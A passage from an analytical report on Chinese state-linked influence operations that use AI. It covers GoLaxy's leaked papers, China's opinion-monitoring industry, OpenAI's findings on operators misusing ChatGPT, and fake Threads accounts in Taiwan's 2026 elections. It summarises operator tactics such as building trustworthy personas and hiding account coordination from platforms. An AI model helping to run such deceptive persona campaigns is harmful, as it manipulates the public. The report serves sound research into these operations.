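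GoLaxy's clients include Party internet offices in Qinghai and Tibet and a customer listed in procurement records only as "A Unit", a label that military and intelligence bodies often use to hide their names. GoLaxy has also listed security and military clients on its website. According to the papers, it worked for the Ministry of State Security and for internal security agencies, and former American officials told The Times that US intelligence had information confirming this. The claim about front-line units of the Strategic Support Force has no such support. GoLaxy presumably made that claim before the PLA abolished the force in April 2024, so the claim too probably refers to an early version of the system.

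A client list doesn't show what each client bought. An internet office in Qinghai probably wanted to monitor local complaints. The military customers could have bought the same monitoring service, or GoPro, or a database of Taiwanese politicians. Domino Theory's *China Seeks to Shape the Cross-Strait Battlefield Through Cognitive Warfare* reports that the PLA commissioned companies like GoLaxy to build such databases.

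Another leak suggests that the PLA was dealing with such companies years earlier. Audio files that appeared online in October 2025 allegedly record the head of a Strategic Support Force research institute talking to the manager of a Beijing data company before the 2018 election for mayor of Kaohsiung. Taiwan accused the PLA of interfering in that year's local elections, which included the Kaohsiung race. The Taipei Times reports that the recordings imply a budget of 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for that race and the 2020 presidential election. The manager allegedly boasts that the company's data on Taiwanese Facebook accounts has grown from 5.8 million to 60 million and will reach 100 million. Taiwan has only about 23 million people, so if the recording is genuine, the company was either exaggerating to the PLA or counting accounts in a very unusual way.

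### The public sentiment industry

Ohlberg thinks GoLaxy is an ordinary member of a large industry. She bases this on the leaked papers, company websites, Chinese press reports and procurement records. Companies in this public sentiment industry sell services for monitoring and steering online opinion, mostly to government bodies and mainly within China.

GoLaxy's industry exists because Chinese officials can lose their careers over a scandal that spreads online. GoLaxy's advertising in 2009 cited Sanlu, the dairy company whose contaminated milk powder had caused a national outcry the year before. In 2016 the central government made offices at every level responsible for responding promptly to such incidents. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax bureaus then began buying software to warn them when criticism was building. ChinaFile's *Message Control*, an earlier study that Ohlberg co-wrote,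 describes one company, Warming High Tech, advising its clients on public opinion during the first COVID outbreak.

No company dominates this market. Beijing TRS, which is publicly listed, counts the Ministry of State Security among its customers. Eefung runs a joint research centre with the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Anting works with the Harbin Institute of Technology on autonomous systems for intervening on social media, including X. Other vendors belong to state media such as *People's Daily* and Xinhua, and the Academy of Sciences has several spin-offs besides GoLaxy. GoLaxy's files list one of these spin-offs, Zhongke Ruijian, as a partner for creating virtual personas, so GoLaxy may have depended on another company for the personas, the part of GoPro that most alarmed the Vanderbilt researchers.

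Competing vendors have a reason to call their products intelligent, but people still do most of the writing and posting. Party and government departments have long paid or ordered people to post helpful comments, and the Communist Youth League organises some 20 million part-time volunteers. The industry's "smart commenting" products mostly manage this workforce. One product, "Army Dog", lets administrators assign tasks, hand out talking points and coordinate when and where people comment. A rival product from Beijing Wisdom Star also relies on human commenters. Its three main advertised features are monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance.

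Language models are starting to change this. Several companies have built DeepSeek's R1 into their products or used it as the basis for their own models. Ohlberg expects the biggest gains abroad, where the industry, like the PLA, is short of linguists. However, GoLaxy has publicly claimed that DeepSeek made opinion monitoring more effective, which is very different from using it to run personas.

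The domestic origins also help explain some of the Chinese activity on foreign platforms. Chinese citizens and emigrants use X and Facebook, and a scandal can start there, so even officials in small cities with little contact abroad now want their suppliers to cover Western sites and control thousands of fake accounts. A fake account on X may be run for a city propaganda office trying to reach other Chinese people. The companies' tools are better suited to that purpose than to persuading foreigners. The authorities can also delete domestic posts that the commenters fail to drown out, which they usually can't do on foreign platforms.

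### How far the system was in use

Goldstein and Benson wrote in August 2025 that AI-driven propaganda was "operational, sophisticated and already reshaping how public opinion can be manipulated". Benson added that cost, scale and human labour no longer limited it. Ohlberg read the same papers and found that GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating fake personas on platforms such as Facebook. The company called Western platforms "uncontrolled overseas environments". Ohlberg concludes that fully autonomous systems are still mostly in testing.

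The files identify some of GoLaxy's fake accounts. Citing Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, Ohlberg reports that researchers who examined these accounts found them at an early stage of development, with no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. This is her best evidence because it rests on an examination of the accounts, while the description of GoPro as adaptive and nearly undetectable comes from GoLaxy itself.

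The complaints in the papers are also more credible than the boasts, because a company selling fake personas gains nothing by admitting that it struggles to create them. The complaint about lack of funds is somewhat less reliable, since a company asking for money has a reason to say it has too little. But outside figures suggest a modest business. The Wire China gives a valuation of $44.2 million in August 2022, and The Record reports nearly 1,000 employees.

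In their work for RAND, Marcellino and colleagues treated acquiring accounts as a minor obstacle. GoLaxy's trouble with accounts suggests it is a bigger one. A model can write Uncle Chen's posts, but GoLaxy still has to get a Facebook account for him and keep it active.

The papers support the word "operational" for the data collection and probably for some campaigns with fake accounts, at least one of which resembled an old-fashioned troll farm, but not for the automated personas. The university's announcement was more careful than the essay, saying that GoLaxy had "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese information operations who considers GoLaxy "incredibly important", told The Times that the question was whether the Chinese could do what they said they could, because "information operations are harder than they sound".

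This evidence mainly describes GoLaxy between 2020 and 2023. The company has since gained access to much better models, and its accounts may have matured. In the podcast discussion *The GoLaxy Revelations*, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) warn that fake accounts have become harder to detect because platforms have cut back the teams that look for them. Those cuts could ease the problem that GoLaxy complained about.

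## Observed operations and whether intent predicts effectiveness

### The record to 2024

The PLA may have interfered in Taiwan's 2018 local elections, but any interference in the January 2020 presidential election achieved very little. Beijing wanted Tsai Ing-wen to lose, and she won a second term with 57 percent of the vote.

AI-made material began to appear in 2023. That September, Microsoft reported that accounts it linked to China had been posting AI-generated images since about March, and that real users engaged with these more than with earlier, cruder pictures. In December the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, described a network of at least 30 YouTube channels that it called "Shadow Play". The channels used AI voice-overs to praise Chinese technology and disparage the United States, and had collected nearly 120 million views. Most observed operations, including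 the AI-voiced videos about Tsai, reached much smaller audiences. The institute could not establish that the Chinese government ran the Shadow Play channels.

### A police user's reports

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user used it to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert campaigns against the Party's critics at home and abroad. According to these reports, 300 operators worked on such campaigns in the user's province, and other provinces had similar teams. The operators used thousands of accounts on more than 300 foreign platforms and had a list of over 100 tactics. Teams in the province had also tried Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see how they used them.

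In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included posting negative comments about her, sending complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and stirring up anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the user came back with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

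OpenAI's investigators then searched for the campaign online and found a small number of posts with its hashtag, "right-wing symbiont", on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site. No video on the YouTube channel they found had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. The user estimated that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days, so the investigators probably missed part of it.

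Another status report covers a much larger effort, in which the user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, under 0.3 percent, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. The operators had no reason to understate their results, and some of those shares may have come from their own accounts.

The same teams may have had more success at intimidation. They spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. They also claimed to have filed thousands of abuse reports against another critic, Hui Bo, whose X account was restricted when OpenAI checked. The status reports describe dissidents who lost followers, posted less or gave up. OpenAI could not confirm all of this, but a campaign can frighten one person into silence without reaching a wide audience. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*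 therefore argues that likes and retweets are the wrong measure of Chinese operations. That is fair for harassment, but it doesn't apply to the campaign against Takaichi, which was supposed to turn the Japanese public against her and hardly reached anyone.

China's foreign ministry rejected the allegations as groundless, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026).

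### Data centres and tariffs

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two more groups of users. OpenAI named the first "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members probably worked for a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients, which would make them part of the public sentiment industry. They posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Fake accounts posted the results on X with links to real news stories.

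These users also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. One of their work reports, which covered Facebook, recommended building trustworthy personas, starting with content about daily life, and having the accounts interact so that the engagement looked natural. It also advised keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Li's 2019 design has similar features, but in this operation people planned the work and used a model for parts of it.

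The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, and one member called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. The group ordered batches of comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, some in Italian, Japanese and the traditional characters used in Taiwan. OpenAI linked the group to a network on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised.

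Most of the posts drew little or no engagement. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from one to six by how far they spread. OpenAI has a motive to exaggerate the threat, since it needs data centres and one of the networks attacked it by name, so its finding that almost nobody responded is credible. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was not familiar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026).

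In late August X said it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, of which only 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. X did not disclose how many people saw the posts, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. The article also quoted a venture capitalist's claim that negative sentiment about data centres "started with China", but nothing X or OpenAI published supports that claim.

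DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact. She cites six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. They produced 705,864 tweets, 84 percent of which got no likes.

Some small networks get more views than their follower counts would predict. *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, describes more than 330 fake accounts probably connected to China. According to BusinessWorld, six of them, each with fewer than ten followers, attracted nearly 18,000 views and hundreds of likes, shares and replies for posts about Donald Trump and fentanyl. That is about 3,000 views per account, which is modest even if all the viewers were real.

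### Taiwan's 2026 local elections

Taiwan elected mayors and county chiefs on 28 November 2026, fifteen months after the GoLaxy papers became news. The Chinese-linked activity that Doublethink Lab found around the mid-2025 recall votes was crude. NewsGuard describes 51 accounts that posed as Taiwanese women on dating sites and posted the same political slogan 91 times.

Operators had better tools by 2026. A team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found a line from an AI prompt in the editing history of a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. The prompt asked for a rewrite in traditional characters for a Taiwanese audience, in no more than 500 words (Jao, 2026, *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*). Somebody deleted the line within two minutes. Rewriting a post this way removes the simplified characters that gave away some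 earlier posts.

Vanderbilt researchers worked with Doublethink Lab to study accounts active in October and November, using a tool that compares the language of people and automated accounts. They found accounts run by people, accounts run by AI, and mixtures of the two, which they called "cyberborgs". According to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, many accounts posted about food, animals and celebrities before gradually adding posts that supported unification. Some spent months posting provocative AI-generated pictures on Instagram, then began posting about politics on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, as the vote approached. Others appeared to support the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) while boosting pro-China accounts.

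Uncle Chen resembles the accounts in this operation. Base 311's researchers had recommended much the same approach in 2018, but the tactic is obvious enough that others could have thought of it, so its use doesn't show that the PLA ran the accounts. Some of the accounts were active during business hours, which suggests that people ran them. The researchers who studied the operation found no evidence of the individually targeted messages that GoLaxy had planned.

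Estimates of the accounts' reach vary widely. In October, Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information from China in nine months, up about 48 percent, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how many people read them.

Taiwanese officials reported nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). Almost all the accounts were less than four months old, and 2,400 fell into 27 clusters with similar Chinese names and different numbers. Officials said the accounts often posed as ordinary Taiwanese users interested in things like fortune-telling, then announced that they had lost faith in the ruling party and would not vote. Meta replied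 that none of the flagged accounts had posted about the election and that most had no followers. The officials may have been describing other accounts, or the operators may have been holding the flagged ones in reserve. Either way, the flagged accounts are poor evidence of influence on voters.

The same officials gave Meta a list of about 260 accounts that had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, mostly attacks on the DPP. Taiwan counted 2.35 million interactions with the videos, or roughly 1,100 each. That is far better than the police unit managed, even if fake accounts supplied some of the interactions.

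On 4 December, Doublethink Lab published a larger figure of more than 25 million views for posts from 100 suspected China-linked Threads accounts, an average of more than 250,000 per account, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). One person can account for hundreds of views, and some views may have been of harmless posts. But if Doublethink Lab is right about who ran the accounts, it is no longer safe to say that Chinese campaigns reach almost nobody, at least in Taiwan.

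It is not known whether any of this changed votes. Experts told Chew (2026), in *Tackling doubt and distrust*, that disinformation can erode trust in democracy even if it does not directly influence how people vote. One Taiwanese official thought the aim was to make people so disgusted with democracy that they would not vote. Such an effect would be hard to measure because Taiwanese voters have many other reasons to be disgusted with politicians.

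### RAND's forecasts and what followed

In 2023 the RAND researchers warned that by 2024 China might be able to produce content tailored to people across a whole country. They were right about the technology, since by 2024 anyone with a modest budget could generate that much text. By 2026 a police user, a provincial contractor and a content farm had all used language models for some of this work.

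The forecast was less accurate about how quickly Chinese organisations would use the technology. Nearly three years after the 2024 election, investigators who knew GoLaxy's plans better than almost anyone had still not found evidence of individually tailored messages in Taiwan. Such messages are hard to spot from outside because each reader sees a different one. A forecast of what China could do also isn't refuted if China doesn't do it. But people who had read the warnings in 2023 would probably have expected Chinese operations to go beyond cartoons that got no likes.

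### Why intent might predict effectiveness

AI addresses weaknesses that PLA authors and Chinese companies have complained about for years, especially the shortage of people who know foreign languages. The Takaichi campaign's first hashtag was in unidiomatic Japanese, and accounts posting the same memes switched to a more natural version in November. A good language model could have corrected the phrase before the first post. AI also addresses a shortage of labour. If 300 people in one province can make 50,000 posts by mostly manual methods, the same people could make millions with a model. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (October 2026) accepts that generative AI can raise both the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but questions whether they influence public opinion.

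Chinese operators also persist. Spamouflage, a large pro-China network that Meta connected to Chinese law enforcement in 2023, has continued despite years of removals and poor results. An organisation that keeps funding campaigns after earlier ones fail can try many approaches and needs only a few to work. The change in Taiwan from one slogan posted 91 times to accounts with months of history suggests that some operators are learning. However, persistence also fits Beauchamp-Mustafaga's suggestion that officials are funding ineffective campaigns to please Xi.

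The campaigns that investigators catch may also be the worst-run ones. OpenAI can see only people who use its models, and the police user's colleagues were already using Chinese ones. Most of the operators identified so far appear to be police or contractors, while Li and Base 311 wrote for the PLA. A provincial police unit's failure is weak evidence of what a specialised military unit could do. This is a reason to be uncertain about the PLA, but it isn't evidence that the PLA is running successful campaigns.

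### Why it might not

OpenAI's February report describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. The user generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and different X accounts posted six of them. The most successful tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote all the tweets, so the size of the account probably mattered much more than the quality of the text.

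Another Russian campaign, Storm-1516, reached people through social media influencers who already had audiences. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University tracked 11 of its invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Many of these stories contained a word not previously connected with him, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count how often it appeared alongside his name. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) report their finding that each story made up, on average, about 8 percent of all talk about Zelenskyy on X in its first week. A state can therefore get foreigners to talk about its lies without thousands of lifelike personas. Chinese operators have shown some interest in this approach. The police user claimed that the Takaichi campaign had asked Japanese influencers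 for support.

Party-approved messages are also a handicap. The tariff group told ChatGPT to draw Trump but never Xi. The data-centre group had a much better subject, a real American grievance that did not require anyone to praise China, but it also failed, which suggests that a more popular message would not be enough without a way to reach people.

Officials and vendors also gain by exaggerating in their planning documents. Rybar's user had ChatGPT edit proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious with an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, but OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground. Papers leaked in 2024 from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow contractor that copied Western news sites, offer a closer comparison with GoLaxy. The political scientist Thomas Rid, who examined the papers, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the agency had misled its own government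 about how well its campaigns worked.

Reach outside Taiwan has also stayed low since operators adopted AI. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) found that AI-generated imagery had made Spamouflage more sophisticated, but that it still got little genuine attention from Tibetans. The greater reach in Taiwan isn't clear evidence that AI makes operations more effective either. Chinese operators share a language with the Taiwanese and have studied them for decades, so they needed a model's help least there.

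### A worked example

Planning documents are weak evidence of future success because failed programmes write plans too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 state influence programmes will become effective, and that 90 percent of the effective programmes and 80 percent of the ineffective ones produce a detailed planning document. That gives 18 effective programmes with a document and 64 ineffective ones. An investigator who finds such a document should therefore raise the estimated chance of effectiveness only from 20 percent to 18 in 82, or about 22 percent.

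If sustained engagement by real users appears in 50 percent of effective programmes and 5 percent of ineffective ones, it will turn up in 10 of the 20 effective programmes and 4 of the 80 ineffective ones. Finding it in a programme therefore raises the chance that the programme is effective to 10 in 14, or about 71 percent.

| Evidence found | Effective programmes (of 20) | Ineffective programmes (of 80) | Chance of effectiveness |
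|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Planning document | 18 | 64 | about 22% |
| Sustained real engagement | 10 | 4 | about 71% |
| No sustained engagement | 10 | 76 | about 12% |

In this example, finding no engagement lowers the chance that a programme is effective only to about 12 percent, because half of the effective programmes don't show any. The chance should fall by less if platforms are especially bad at catching effective campaigns.

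An internal test showing that real readers had changed their minds would be better evidence of effectiveness than a plan. Failed programmes would rarely have such a result, so it would considerably raise the chance that the programme worked. The GoLaxy papers contain complaints about creating accounts, which are evidence against effectiveness. The 25 million views Doublethink Lab reported could count as sustained engagement, but only if most of the viewers were real people, they were looking at the political posts, and the accounts really were Chinese.
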